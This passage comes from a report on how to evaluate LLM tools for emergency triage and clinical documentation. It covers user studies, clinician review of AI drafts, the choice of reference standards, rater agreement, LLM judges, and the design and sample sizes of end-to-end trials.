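The often-quoted fall from 95% to 34% is in accuracy at naming a condition. Deciding what to do matters more in an emergency. The models started much lower on that task, and the fall was about 12 points. Participants with a model did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action. They did worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

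Information was lost both before and after the models answered. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full text, partly because participants left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants did only slightly better than this at picking out the correct ones, which made up 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers.

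The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the right advice, to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants did not predict these results. The models scored over 80% on some sets of licensing exam questions, yet fewer than 20% of participants identified the conditions those questions covered. The researchers also replaced the participants with LLMs instructed to act as patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and struggled with different scenarios than people did. A developer who tests a system only with simulated users could therefore misjudge how often real users will fail and in which scenarios.

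In the study by Bean and colleagues, the models scored 95% on ten scenarios, and people using the models answered correctly 34% of the time. No patient or clinician took part. *The Clinical AI Benchmark to Bedside Accuracy Gap* (Wondrasek, 2026) misreports this as a system that scores 95% on a medical licensing examination and is right 34% of the time at the bedside. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better alone, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether that would help users or only widen the gap between the two scores.

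A triage nurse knows which symptoms matter and would leave out fewer of them, so the 34% is not a reliable estimate for nurses. But clinicians can still fail to benefit from good advice. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians with an LLM did only slightly better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the LLM alone.

### Doctors checking drafts

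Developers often rely on a clinician to catch the software's mistakes. A 2026 trial, summarised in Yesil's *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (2026), tested this with discharge documents in a paediatric emergency department. The researchers randomised 153 children and analysed 117. For 59 of them, staff assembled the documents from standard templates. For the other 58, doctors reviewed drafts written by an LLM running on the hospital's own computers.

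Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the record didn't support (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%). Overall, 20 of the 44 errors remained. The numbers are small, but a gap this wide is hard to attribute to chance.

A doctor can notice an invented statement because it describes something that didn't happen, such as an examination that nobody performed. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it replaces something that was in the record with something that looks just as natural. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate. Transcription errors such as "days" for "hours" are similar, so clinicians will probably miss many of those too, though this trial did not test them.

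Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records for physicians as seriously consequential. But with only 58 LLM drafts, serious errors could still occur in up to about 5% of documents. Families understood the visit about equally well in both groups, so the trial found neither a clear benefit nor a clear harm.

Editing can also make a draft worse. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues had six emergency physicians in South Korea write notes for 50 cases with and without an LLM's draft. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, the edited drafts scored higher for completeness than notes written without a draft (4.23 against 4.03 out of 5), but lower than the unedited drafts (4.34).

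The most favourable evidence comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a 2026 trial of AMIE, a medical LLM from Google. General cardiologists reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists who worked with AMIE identified most of it and made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% figure leaves out any invented content that the cardiologists believed. They were assessing complex cases in their own specialty, while a triage nurse sees every kind of patient and may have only a few minutes.

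### What clinician review can be assumed to catch

A clinician who knows the patient will probably remove most invented content, though 4 of 22 such statements remained in the discharge trial. There is much less reason to expect clinicians to catch a believable error substituted for the correct detail. There is also no good evidence here that they notice omissions, which requires remembering the missing fact or going back to the record. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports that 47% of 100 summaries by GPT-4, now an old model, left out clinically relevant information, mostly from the patient's history or physical examination.

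Review also does little when the software is right and the clinician is wrong, as with the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed despite an alert. The trials above provide almost no evidence of how often clinicians follow bad advice, because the Copenhagen researchers removed the calls that could have shown it.

Whether a clinician catches an error depends largely on what they can compare the output with. The triage nurse who dictated the chest-pain report knows that the man's pain did not ease with rest, and so has a good chance of spotting the error if the screen shows "pain relieved by rest". If the screen shows only a triage level, the level is less urgent than the man needs, and the nurse has no sign that a word is missing from the report.

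Counting edits does not show whether review is working, because an edit log cannot include the errors that clinicians overlooked. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) found that clinicians often correct names, drug doses and test details. In the discharge trial, doctors edited 83% of the drafts but still left almost half the errors in place. Yesil recommends comparing the software's unedited output with the final record and counting the errors that remain. A hospital could do the same for triage advice if it keeps the audio, the transcript and the original suggestion.

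## Whose judgment should the system be measured against?

Before testers can count a system's errors, they have to decide what the right answers were, and emergency clinicians often disagree about that. For most decisions, the best available standard is the judgment of a panel of clinicians who review each case separately, without knowing what the system or the original staff chose. A senior colleague settles any disagreements. Testers should also check what later happened to the patients, because panels and outcome records are prone to different errors.

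### Five possible standards

| Standard | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision made at the time | Already on record for thousands of patients | Includes the mistakes of hurried staff |
| One independent expert | Quick and cheap | Another expert might answer differently |
| Blinded panel with adjudication | Individual habits partly cancel out | Costly, and members may share the same mistaken beliefs |
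| Guideline rules | Anyone can check the reasoning | The rules leave many patients to judgment |
| Later outcomes | Less dependent on anyone's opinion of the case | Treatment changes the outcome |

Clinicians' recorded decisions are the most convenient standard. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, for example, scored models by how often they matched the ESI levels in MIMIC-IV-ED, a public database of American emergency visits. But *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* cites American data in which 32.2% of ESI levels were wrong (28.9% too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough). On records with that error rate, a model that gave every patient the correct level would score 67.8%, while one that reproduced every recorded level, mistakes included, would score 100%.

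A better reference raises this ceiling but does not remove it. A test of agreement counts the system as wrong whenever it differs from the reference, so the test cannot show that the system is better than the reference. To show that, testers must score both against a second standard. A clinician's signature on a record does not solve the problem, because doctors overlook errors, as they did in the discharge trial that Yesil summarised.

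A single expert may be a poor reference even when a published scheme defines the categories. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted the same 30 written cases into three classes of cardiovascular risk. Their agreement with the adjudicated answers ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.15 to 0.93, so a team that relied on one of them could have had an excellent or nearly useless standard.

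Guidelines also leave room for judgment. Two nurses can apply the ESI correctly and still predict different resource needs for the same stable patient. In the Hong Kong retrieval study, access to the written guideline helped the LLM most with patients in immediate danger, while past cases helped most in the middle categories. The rules are probably clearest for the sickest patients and leave more to experience for the others.

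Outcomes have a different problem, which is that early treatment changes them. Suppose 100 patients arrive with a serious infection, all needing immediate treatment. Nurses recognise 80 and treat them early, but 10 of those still end up in intensive care. The other 20 wait, and 10 of them also end up there. A researcher who defines "urgent" as "went to intensive care" would count only 20 urgent patients, conclude that the nurses recognised 10 of them, and count the other 70 patients treated early as false alarms.

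A program that flagged only the 20 patients the nurses missed would, by the same definition, also catch 10 of the 20 urgent patients, with only 10 false alarms. It would look far better than the nurses, although it would have left 80 seriously ill people waiting.

Outcomes are a more reliable standard when treatment cannot change them, as with the confirmed cardiac arrests in the Copenhagen trial. An outcome this clear is rarely available for triage.

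### Why experts disagree

Emergency clinicians judge patients on a few minutes' information, and many patients fall near the line between two triage levels. The two senior nurses in the Hong Kong study still agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.887, but they were reading the same typed notes. Two nurses at a triage desk might ask different questions and learn different facts. In the Lille study, the nurses' levels matched a physician panel's in only 30.3% of cases, perhaps partly because the nurses had seen the patients and the panel had not.

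Clinicians find it harder to agree about harm. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had ten people with clinical backgrounds rate the same 50 errors by AI systems. The raters' agreement on whether a decision carried moderate or severe potential harm was barely above chance (kappa = 0.16). Chen and colleagues explain that clinicians differ over which omissions count, how long an action can wait, and where moderate harm becomes severe.

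Training and written scales do not remove these differences. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists used a calibrated rubric to rate 360 LLM responses. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree completely and about 0 when they agree no better than chance, was between 0.087 and 0.295. The researchers think each psychiatrist applied a personal framework shaped by experience and culture as well as by guidelines. Yesil (2026), in *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI*, describes a similar difficulty with a 10-point tool for AI health advice, where expert clinicians struggled to agree on whether the advice was acceptable.

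Raters can give similar marks and still have a low agreement coefficient. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, experts rated LLM answers to questions about emergency visits, and the intraclass correlations for four qualities ran from −0.18 to 0.05. Yet between 65% and 79% of the ratings were favourable. The coefficient can fall to zero when the answers are all about equally good, because raters then have little real difference to detect.

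*LongQAEval* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed more on whether an answer was correct when they rated it sentence by sentence instead of as a whole. Their judgments about how well it communicated risk remained inconsistent.

### Cases on which emergency physicians split

A benchmark can handle disagreement by keeping the disputed cases and scoring them differently. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 914 cases from five public datasets of chatbot conversations, forum posts, patient messages and written case descriptions. Each case has one of four acuity levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

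The original labels for 247 cases fitted these levels, so the team kept them. Twenty emergency physicians rated the other 667, with five working independently on each case. They could choose two adjacent levels if both were defensible. The team classed the 217 cases with widely spread ratings as ambiguous and the other 450 as consensus cases. Together with the 247 that kept their original labels, this made a consensus set of 697 cases, about a third of which the physician panel never rated.

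Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that allows for several raters, was 0.863 for the 450 cases and 0.041 for the 217. The 0.863 does not measure how well emergency physicians agree in general, because the team had already removed the cases on which the physicians disagreed. The physicians split on 217 of 667 cases, or 33%, which is more informative.

Linzmayer and colleagues measured accuracy on the 527 consensus cases with a single correct level. Twelve models chose that level in 53.3% to 85.3% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest. The models also replied freely, as they would to a member of the public, and another model judged how much urgency each reply conveyed. In these free replies, Claude Opus 4.7's under-triage rate rose from 7.1% to 25.6%, and every other model's rate rose too. In emergencies, replies often began with milder advice, such as contacting a doctor,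 and mentioned the warning signs only later. Testers therefore have to check both the level a model picks from a list and the words the user will read against the standard.

The ambiguous cases show how much a result can depend on one expert. The team gave GPT-5.4 the ratings from a panel of five emergency physicians for each case and asked it to choose a level. A physician then reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 10 of them, but with the panel's median rating on only 6. With that physician as the sole reference, GPT-5.4 would have scored higher than the panel. These cases were the hardest to agree on, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

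### One triage system, two standards

The Hong Kong study is unusual because it scored the same triage system against both a panel of nurses and later outcomes. The researchers sampled 236 visits to Princess Margaret Hospital in 2023. Two nurses with more than ten years of emergency experience assigned each visit a triage category, using only what staff had known at triage and without seeing the original category. A third senior nurse settled disagreements. The LLM, DeepSeek-V3, received the same information, either alone or with guideline sections and similar visits drawn from 3,000 past cases.

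Retrieval raised the system's exact agreement with the panel from 54.2% to 80.2%, and its weighted kappa from 0.801 to 0.902. The researchers compared the 0.902 with the nurses' 0.887 and concluded that the system was as consistent as the experts. That comparison favours the system, because 0.887 is the two nurses' agreement with each other, while 0.902 is the system's agreement with a consensus built from their answers. Each nurse would match the consensus whenever the two nurses agreed, and in some of the remaining cases too, so on average they would probably score above 0.887 against the consensus. A fairer test would compare each nurse with a panel that did not include that nurse.

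The reported confidence interval for the system's kappa, 0.901 to 0.904, is also misleadingly narrow. It reflects only variation between five runs on the same 236 patients and leaves out uncertainty about how the system would do with other patients.

The researchers grouped the categories into immediate, urgent and non-urgent, and reported that the retrieval system under-triaged 3 of 236 patients (1.3%). All three were among the 46 patients whom the panel considered immediate, so the rate for that group was 6.5%. The LLM without retrieval under-triaged none of the 46, but it over-triaged 68 patients overall, compared with 30 for the retrieval system.

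For the second standard, the researchers followed up 226 of the patients and sorted them into three tiers. Thirteen had a severe course, with, for example, dangerously abnormal vital signs, emergency surgery or death. Another 117 had a moderate course, needing a hospital bed or substantial treatment such as intravenous drugs. The other 96 had a mild course. The nurses in the table are those who triaged the patients at the time.

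| | Triage nurses | LLM alone | LLM with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or moderate course, placed in categories 1 to 3 | 117 of 130 (90.0%) | 122 of 130 (93.8%) | 124 of 130 (95.4%) |
| Mild course, placed in categories 4 or 5 | 78 of 96 (81%) | 66 of 96 (69%) | 77 of 96 (80%) |
| Weighted harm per 100 patients | 19.5 | 20.4 | 13.7 |

The retrieval system recognised more of the seriously ill patients than the original nurses did, with about the same number of false alarms. Measuring its agreement with a panel could not have provided this evidence.

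The advantage is less certain than it looks, because the moderate tier depends partly on what staff chose to do. A patient's triage category can influence who gets a drip or a bed, so nurses may have helped to bring about the outcomes that later confirmed their decisions. The tier is also a loose measure of urgency, since a patient may need intravenous antibiotics and still be safe waiting two hours. The retrieval system placed six patients with a moderate course in the low categories, and the expert panel appears from the figures to have put all six there too. The panel may have been wrong about these patients, or their cases may not have been urgent.

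The harm score depends on the weights the researchers chose. It adds 5 points for each severely ill patient placed in the low categories, 2 for each moderately ill patient placed there, and 1 for each mildly ill patient placed too high. With these weights, the nurses total 44 points and the LLM alone 46. If the middle weight were 3 instead of 2, the nurses would total 57 and the LLM alone 54, reversing their order. The retrieval system has the lowest total either way, but its lead over the nurses was not statistically significant (P = .29).

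None of the three placed any of the 13 severely ill patients in the low categories. With so few patients, the true rate of that error could still be as high as one in five.

### Raters who see only what the system saw

A blinded comparison can still be unfair if the raters' information is closer to what one side had than to what the other had. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, studied the opening sentence of emergency physicians' notes, which summarises the patient's relevant history and reason for the visit. GPT-4o wrote this sentence from notes on the patient's previous hospital stay. For 99 visits, an emergency physician compared the model's sentence with the treating physician's, in random order and without knowing which was which.

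To protect the blinding, the team gave the model a guide to medical abbreviations, because in early trials it had often spelled out terms that physicians abbreviate.

| Rating out of 5 | GPT-4o | Treating physician |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.18 | 3.40 |
| Completeness | 3.69 | 3.25 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.88 | 3.21 |

Reviewers preferred the model's sentence in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, with 11 ties. Excluding ties, they preferred the model's in 56.8% of cases (95% confidence interval 46.4% to 66.7%). Because the interval includes 50%, the result is compatible with no difference in preference, although the ratings differ clearly.

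The reviewers judged accuracy against the same past notes that the model had used. The treating physicians had also talked to and examined their patients, so anything they learned at the bedside could look made up. One reviewer marked down a physician's sentence because the patient was "not actually on oxygen". The physician may have been wrong, but if the patient had started oxygen since the last hospital stay, the reviewer would have had no way to know.

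Golchini and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry and say the measured advantage is probably an upper bound. They excluded 12 other visits in which the physician's sentence and the model's input gave different reasons for the visit, but this removes only the most obvious conflicts.

Only one reviewer judged each case, so the study could not measure agreement between reviewers. The 21 reviewers differed considerably in strictness. Because the same reviewer rated both sentences for each patient, these differences largely cancel out of the comparison, but a reviewer's preference for one style of summary does not.

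### Right diagnosis, unsafe steps

Checking only the final answer, even against a perfect reference, would leave most of a patient's care unexamined. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that tests should cover clinical reasoning and the safety of the process as well as the output. Chen and colleagues did this by replaying hospital stays one step at a time, using 96 cardiology admissions from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 emergency admissions to cardiology from the American database MIMIC-IV, and 108 of the staged cases from *ASCENT*.

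At each step, an AI system received only the evidence available so far and its own earlier decisions, not the clinicians' opinions or plans. It then made a decision, which could include a diagnosis, tests, treatments and whether to send the patient home. At the last step, it had to give a final diagnosis.

Raters broke each decision into parts and scored each part for clinical validity, from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (acceptable), and for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The whole decision took the lowest validity score and the highest harm score, including harm from anything the system failed to do. Separate scores are useful because an unjustified test can be unacceptable without being dangerous, and a defensible treatment can still carry risk.

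Three of the ten clinical annotators scored every step in a sample of 300 replayed cases, and the middle score became the reference. A senior physician made the decision if the harm scores differed by two or more points, the validity scores were at opposite ends of the scale, or an annotator disputed a critical action. Senior physicians also reviewed a random 10% of the remaining decisions to check for problems this rule had missed.

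The raters knew the patient's final diagnosis, which helps them notice risks but can bias their judgment with hindsight. Apart from the diagnosis, they therefore saw only the evidence available at each step, and the automated judge was instructed not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis that the evidence did not yet support.

| Cases | Right final diagnosis, but at least one potentially unsafe step before it |
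|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% |
| *ASCENT* | 39.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese hospital replays, but 35.2% of those contained a potentially unsafe step (a harm score of 2 or 3). It therefore reached an acceptable diagnosis without a potentially unsafe step in about 59% of all the replays. Among replays with an acceptable diagnosis, the most common type of failure was leaving out a time-critical action (42.0%), followed by settling on a diagnosis too early (15.0%).

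The three rows can't be used to rank the hospitals, because data rules kept two of the newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, off the MIMIC-IV cases, and a case with more steps has more chances to include an unsafe step. The audit also tested only AI systems, and without the same scores for real clinicians, we can't tell whether 55.2% is worse than ordinary care. The systems' choices also didn't change what happened next in a case, so a system that ordered a test the real team hadn't ordered got no result.

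The researchers also tested how the system responded to correction on 150 errors, either telling it only that its decision was rejected or explaining the problem and the right action. Rejection resolved 24.8% of the errors, and explanation resolved 73.6%. But within the next two steps, a new and unrelated unsafe decision followed 30.2% of the explanations, compared with 19.7% of the rejections. This may be partly because the system kept relying on the correction after new evidence had made it out of date. A test that ended once the original error was resolved would have missed these later decisions.

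### Checking an automated judge

Expert ratings are expensive, so researchers often use an LLM to grade the rest of the cases. Chen and colleagues found that this works better for some questions than others. Their LLM judge agreed moderately with the physicians' reference on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable (kappa 0.54) but poorly on whether a step was potentially unsafe (0.21). It rated 50.0% of decisions unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the physicians. The audit's main results therefore use the physicians' scores.

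In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two successive models from one family also agreed poorly when they graded the severity of the same 171 omissions from clinical notes (kappa 0.177). Grading was more consistent with a written rubric. In a check by two clinicians, 25 of 32 grades matched exactly and the rest were one grade apart. But the rubric also raised the share of omissions that one model family called critical from 51% to 64%.

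Judges do better on narrower tasks. The *AcuityBench* judge only had to identify which of four levels a reply conveyed. It agreed with two of the researchers on 74.8% to 83.8% of the 132 replies they labelled, and the two agreed with each other on 73.3%. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that LLM-written checklists can rank several notes on the same patient about as consistently as clinicians do. This helps in choosing between versions of a system, but the best of several notes may still be unsafe.

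An LLM judge that agrees with physicians in one study may not agree with them in another. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, nine physicians compared notes from two models, and pairs of physicians chose the same note in 62% to 74% of comparisons. An LLM judge agreed with individual physicians in only 46% to 58%, where chance is 50%.

### A defensible procedure

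For the triage pipeline with the microphone, a sound comparison with expert judgment would have these steps:

1. Testers collect the system's advice and the decisions of practising nurses or physicians on the same patients. They put all the answers in one format, so that raters cannot tell which came from software, and afterwards ask the raters to guess.
2. Raters receive what staff could have known at that moment, from a source independent of the system. They need the original recording and vital signs, not the machine's transcript. A panel that read that the man's chest pain eased with rest would probably accept a less urgent level, and the test would count the recogniser's error as a success. Recordings still leave out how the patient looked, so an experienced nurse at the desk could also assign a level before seeing the system's.
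3. At least three clinicians rate each case separately, and a senior clinician settles wide disagreements. None of them is among the people whose decisions the test is scoring.
4. Raters score correctness and potential harm separately, at each step where a wrong decision could hurt the patient. They also record what the system left out.
5. Testers publish how well the raters agreed, for correctness and for harm, and report disputed cases separately. For those cases, they can check whether the system's answer falls within the range the panel considered defensible, instead of forcing a single right answer.
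6. If an LLM grades some of the cases, experts grade a random sample of the same ones, with extra critically ill patients. Testers report whether the LLM was too harsh or too lenient and correct the overall rates accordingly.
7. Testers then compare the system, the clinicians and the panel with later outcomes, preferring facts that were already true at triage, such as a heart attack that blood tests confirm. They have to fix the definition of a serious outcome and the weight of each kind of error before seeing the results.

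## How must an end-to-end study be built, and how many patients does it need?

An end-to-end study runs one fixed version of the whole pipeline on consecutive patients and includes crashes and late answers in its results. The number of patients it needs depends mostly on how rare the most urgent ones are. To show with 95% confidence that a system under-triages fewer than 1 in 100 of the most urgent patients, testers need about 300 such patients with none under-triaged. In Lille, where 0.61% of the recorded patients were in the most urgent class, finding 300 would take about 49,000 consecutive arrivals.

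### What the test has to include

Testers first write down exactly what they are testing. DECIDE-AI, the 2022 guideline for early live studies (Vasey et al.), defines an AI system as the algorithm and its supporting software and hardware. A version is the state of all those components at one point in time. For the triage pipeline with the microphone, the version record would cover the microphone, the speech recogniser, the extraction program, the store of guideline passages, the screen, and the language model with its settings and standing instruction. It should also cover the nurses' training, because the nurses are part of the pipeline.

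The system then needs the inputs it will meet in use: original audio, and records as they stood when the patient arrived. Recording has to start automatically for every patient. In Lille, where volunteer nurses made the recordings, the recorded patients were slightly less urgent than the rest, with an average level of 3.4 against 3.1 on a scale where 1 is the most urgent. Lansiaux and colleagues also excluded 22 cases with incomplete recordings, corrupted files, missing data or transcripts that failed a quality check. Those exclusions are reasonable when building a model, but in a working department a corrupted file is a system failure, and the patient still has to be assessed.

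Outages and delays can greatly change a result. Suppose 300 critically ill patients arrive during a test. The software is down for 12 of them, and its advice for another 18 appears after the nurse has chosen a triage level. The system assigns the right level to 251 of the other 270. A paper could report 93% accuracy (251/270), but only 84% of the critically ill patients (251/300) had the right advice in time. Under the same calculation, the Copenhagen model's sensitivity falls from 85% to about 64%.

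Testers should set the time limit before the study starts. They should also report "no advice" separately from "wrong advice", because a nurse who gets no advice still makes a decision, while wrong advice may lead the nurse to change a good decision.

### Finding the stage that causes a failure

A full run shows how often the pipeline fails but not at which stage. To find out, testers run the pipeline again on the same recordings and replace one input at a time with a perfect one, such as a transcript that a person has checked against the audio. The failures that disappear came from the stages that the perfect input bypasses.

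In this invented example, testers run recordings of 200 critically ill patients through the triage software.

| Input replaced with a perfect one | Patients given the wrong level |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Transcript | 24 |
| List of facts | 18 |
| Guideline passages | 33 |
| List of facts and guideline passages | 15 |

A perfect transcript removes 16 failures, so the recogniser is the first thing to fix. A perfect list of facts bypasses both the recogniser and the extraction program and removes 22 in total, so extraction accounts for about six more. The other 15 failures remain even when the language model receives perfect inputs, which suggests that the cause is the model or its instructions.

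Perfect facts remove 22 failures and perfect passages remove seven, but the two together remove 25 rather than 29, because correct facts also lead the retrieval step to better passages for some patients. Testers who fixed retrieval first would credit it with preventing some failures that a better recogniser would also have prevented.

This method covers only the software. To measure the nurse's part, testers compare the advice on the screen with the level the nurse finally chose. They count how often nurses corrected wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice.

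### When to stop and when to go on

**Recorded cases.** A test on recorded cases can't hurt anyone, so the team should find and fix most faults at this stage. It should stop if the software misses more critically ill patients than nurses currently do, or if the test includes too few of them to tell. After each fix, the team needs new recordings for the final score, because repeatedly adjusting a system on the same cases will fit it to those cases. The team moves to the next stage when the upper limit on dangerous errors is below a figure it chose in advance.

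**Silent trial.** The main reason to stop at this stage is that the system performs worse than it did on the recorded cases. Vasey and colleagues warn that even small differences between training patients and clinic patients can change results significantly and expose patients to unexpected harm. A silent trial also tests the system under a full workload. In Copenhagen, one could have revealed that the servers were too small before dispatchers began to receive alerts. The team must decide beforehand what to do when the hidden output suggests that staff have missed a dying patient. If someone checks the output in time to step in, the trial is safer but no longer completely silent.

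Vasey and colleagues compare early live evaluation to the first two phases of drug testing, which come before a large trial of whether the drug works. Reasons to stop the study include advice that contributes to serious harm, staff accepting bad advice, and staff ignoring nearly all advice. Simulations beforehand will not reveal every problem that staff meet in real use. If the developers change the system partway through, the team should report results from before and after the change separately. A study that finds no harm in 100 patients is still compatible with harm to 3 in every 100, so it can justify a larger study but does not establish that the system is safe.

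The team should start the comparative trial only when the system version is final and staff are used to it. Vasey and colleagues point out that users adjust their trust in a system as they gain experience, so data from the first weeks may not represent later use. There must also be room for improvement, which the Copenhagen trial largely lacked.

When a trial randomises individual patients, the same nurse treats patients with and without the system, and may apply what they learn in one group to the other. Randomising whole shifts or departments reduces this problem but requires more patients, because patients who see the same nurse tend to have similar results.

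### What researchers have to report

DECIDE-AI is a checklist of 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI, that 151 experts from 18 countries helped develop. It focuses on whether the system is useful at small scale, whether it is safe, how people work with it, and how to prepare a larger trial. According to the copy of the checklist in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well*, researchers first identify the study as an early clinical evaluation, then describe the intended patients and users, current practice, and the system's planned place in care. Clinicians count as participants, so researchers also describe them and their experience.

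DECIDE-AI covers how a study is reported, not how it is conducted. A team that did not measure how users improved with practice can satisfy the item on this by saying so and giving a reason. Vasey and colleagues therefore warn that following the checklist does not show that a study is good. The review *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* nevertheless used DECIDE-AI to judge the quality of the six eligible studies it found among 5,987 search results. The Lille team followed TRIPOD-AI, a similar guideline for prediction models, but its headline accuracy appears to combine training and test patients.

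The checklist by Vasey and colleagues omits users' trust and how easily users can interpret the output, because there was no accepted way to measure either. A team could therefore complete it without testing whether false alarms lead staff to discount the alerts.

Two other guidelines cover comparative trials. According to the radiotherapy review *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, SPIRIT-AI applies to the trial plan, in which researchers describe the system, the workflow, and how they will handle inputs and outputs. For a speech pipeline, that would include how they will handle unusable audio. CONSORT-AI applies to the finished trial, for which researchers also report the skills users need, how users interacted with the system, and an analysis of its errors.

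These guidelines predate most clinical research on language models. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies and found that no existing guideline specifically covered how people should rate a model's answers. They proposed 17 qualities for raters to consider, including accuracy, bias, harm and fabrication. TRIPOD-LLM extended the TRIPOD family to language models in 2025. Whichever checklist they use, researchers need to publish the model's exact version, its instructions and settings, and the number of times they ran each case, so that another team can repeat the test.

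### How many patients

If a system fails for a proportion $p$ of patients, the chance that it gets through $n$ patients without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a study sees no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of patients, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 patients without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 300 it could be 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients without a failure.

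One failure in 100 gives an observed rate of 1%, but the usual 95% confidence interval extends to 5.4%. That interval is two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the 3/n rule puts the whole 5% at the upper end. The upper limit would be 4.7% if calculated on the same basis as 3/n. A paper should state which limit it uses.

The sample size for an error rate is the number of patients who could suffer that error. If 5% of arrivals are critically ill, 3,000 consecutive arrivals include only about 150 critical patients. If none of them is under-triaged, the upper confidence limit on their under-triage rate is about 2%, not the 0.1% calculated from all 3,000 arrivals.

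Testers should also plan for some failures. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, within the 1% limit, the chance of no failures in 300 patients is only 22%, so most tests of that size would miss the target. The table shows how many patients in the most urgent class a test needs to keep the upper limit (calculated as for 3/n) at 1%, and how many arrivals that takes if the class makes up 0.61% of patients.

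| Failures observed | Most urgent patients needed | Consecutive arrivals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 49,000 |
| 1 | 473 | 78,000 |
| 2 | 628 | 103,000 |
| 3 | 773 | 127,000 |

Lansiaux and colleagues give about 73,000 visits both as the department's yearly total and as the total for their seven-month study, so 49,000 arrivals would take between five and eight months, depending on which figure is right. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 for the most urgent class would require about half a million arrivals, which would take several years.

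The 0.61% is a rough figure because it comes from four patients out of 657. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17% to 1.55%, so finding 300 of the most urgent patients could take 19,000 to 180,000 arrivals. The true share is probably higher than 0.61%, since the nurses seem to have recorded in calmer moments. A hospital should count its own most urgent patients before planning a study.

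All these numbers are correct only if patients' results are independent. If each nurse sees $m$ patients in the study and the correlation between results for the same nurse's patients is $\rho$, the required number of patients is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 30 patients per nurse and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.45, so a study that would have needed 300 patients needs 735.

### Enriched samples and simulation

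Testers can avoid collecting 49,000 full cases by enriching the sample, which means including every critically ill patient but only a small random share of the others. The smaller sample makes expert review of each case affordable, and testers can measure under-triage among the critically ill directly.

If a study oversamples the most urgent patients, other figures, such as positive predictive value, no longer describe the department. Suppose a sample has 300 of the most urgent patients and 300 others, and the system has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 270 of the first group and 15 of the second, so its positive predictive value is 95%. In a department where 0.61% of patients are in the most urgent class, the same system would flag about 55 of them and 497 other patients among 10,000 arrivals, and its positive predictive value would be 10%.

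Testers can correct for this by weighting. If they include 1 in 100 of the less urgent patients, each one counts as 100. But if even one of them was critically ill, that patient also counts as 100, and the estimate becomes very unstable.

If testers identify critically ill patients by the triage levels that nurses assigned, they leave out the patients whom nurses missed, who have the most to gain from good advice. Searching for later deaths and intensive care admissions finds some of these patients, but early treatment changes who dies or needs intensive care. A silent trial can combine the two approaches by running on every arrival and having experts review all the patients who received a low-urgency level but later deteriorated, along with a random sample of the rest.

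Recruiting from several hospitals is another way to find more patients, and it keeps the natural mix. It takes longer to organise, and a good average may hide one hospital where the system does badly, so the study should report each site's results separately.

In a simulation, researchers can stage a rare emergency, such as a child with meningitis, disconnect the network in the middle of the case, and see whether the nurse notices. They can also insert wrong advice into the system on purpose, which would be unethical with real patients. But actors are not really breathless or afraid, and nurses who know they are in a simulation may check the screen more carefully. Bean and colleagues' study of the public also showed that simulated users can fail on different cases from real users. Simulation can therefore help researchers find out what can go wrong, but it cannot show how often it will.

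### Showing that a system is no worse

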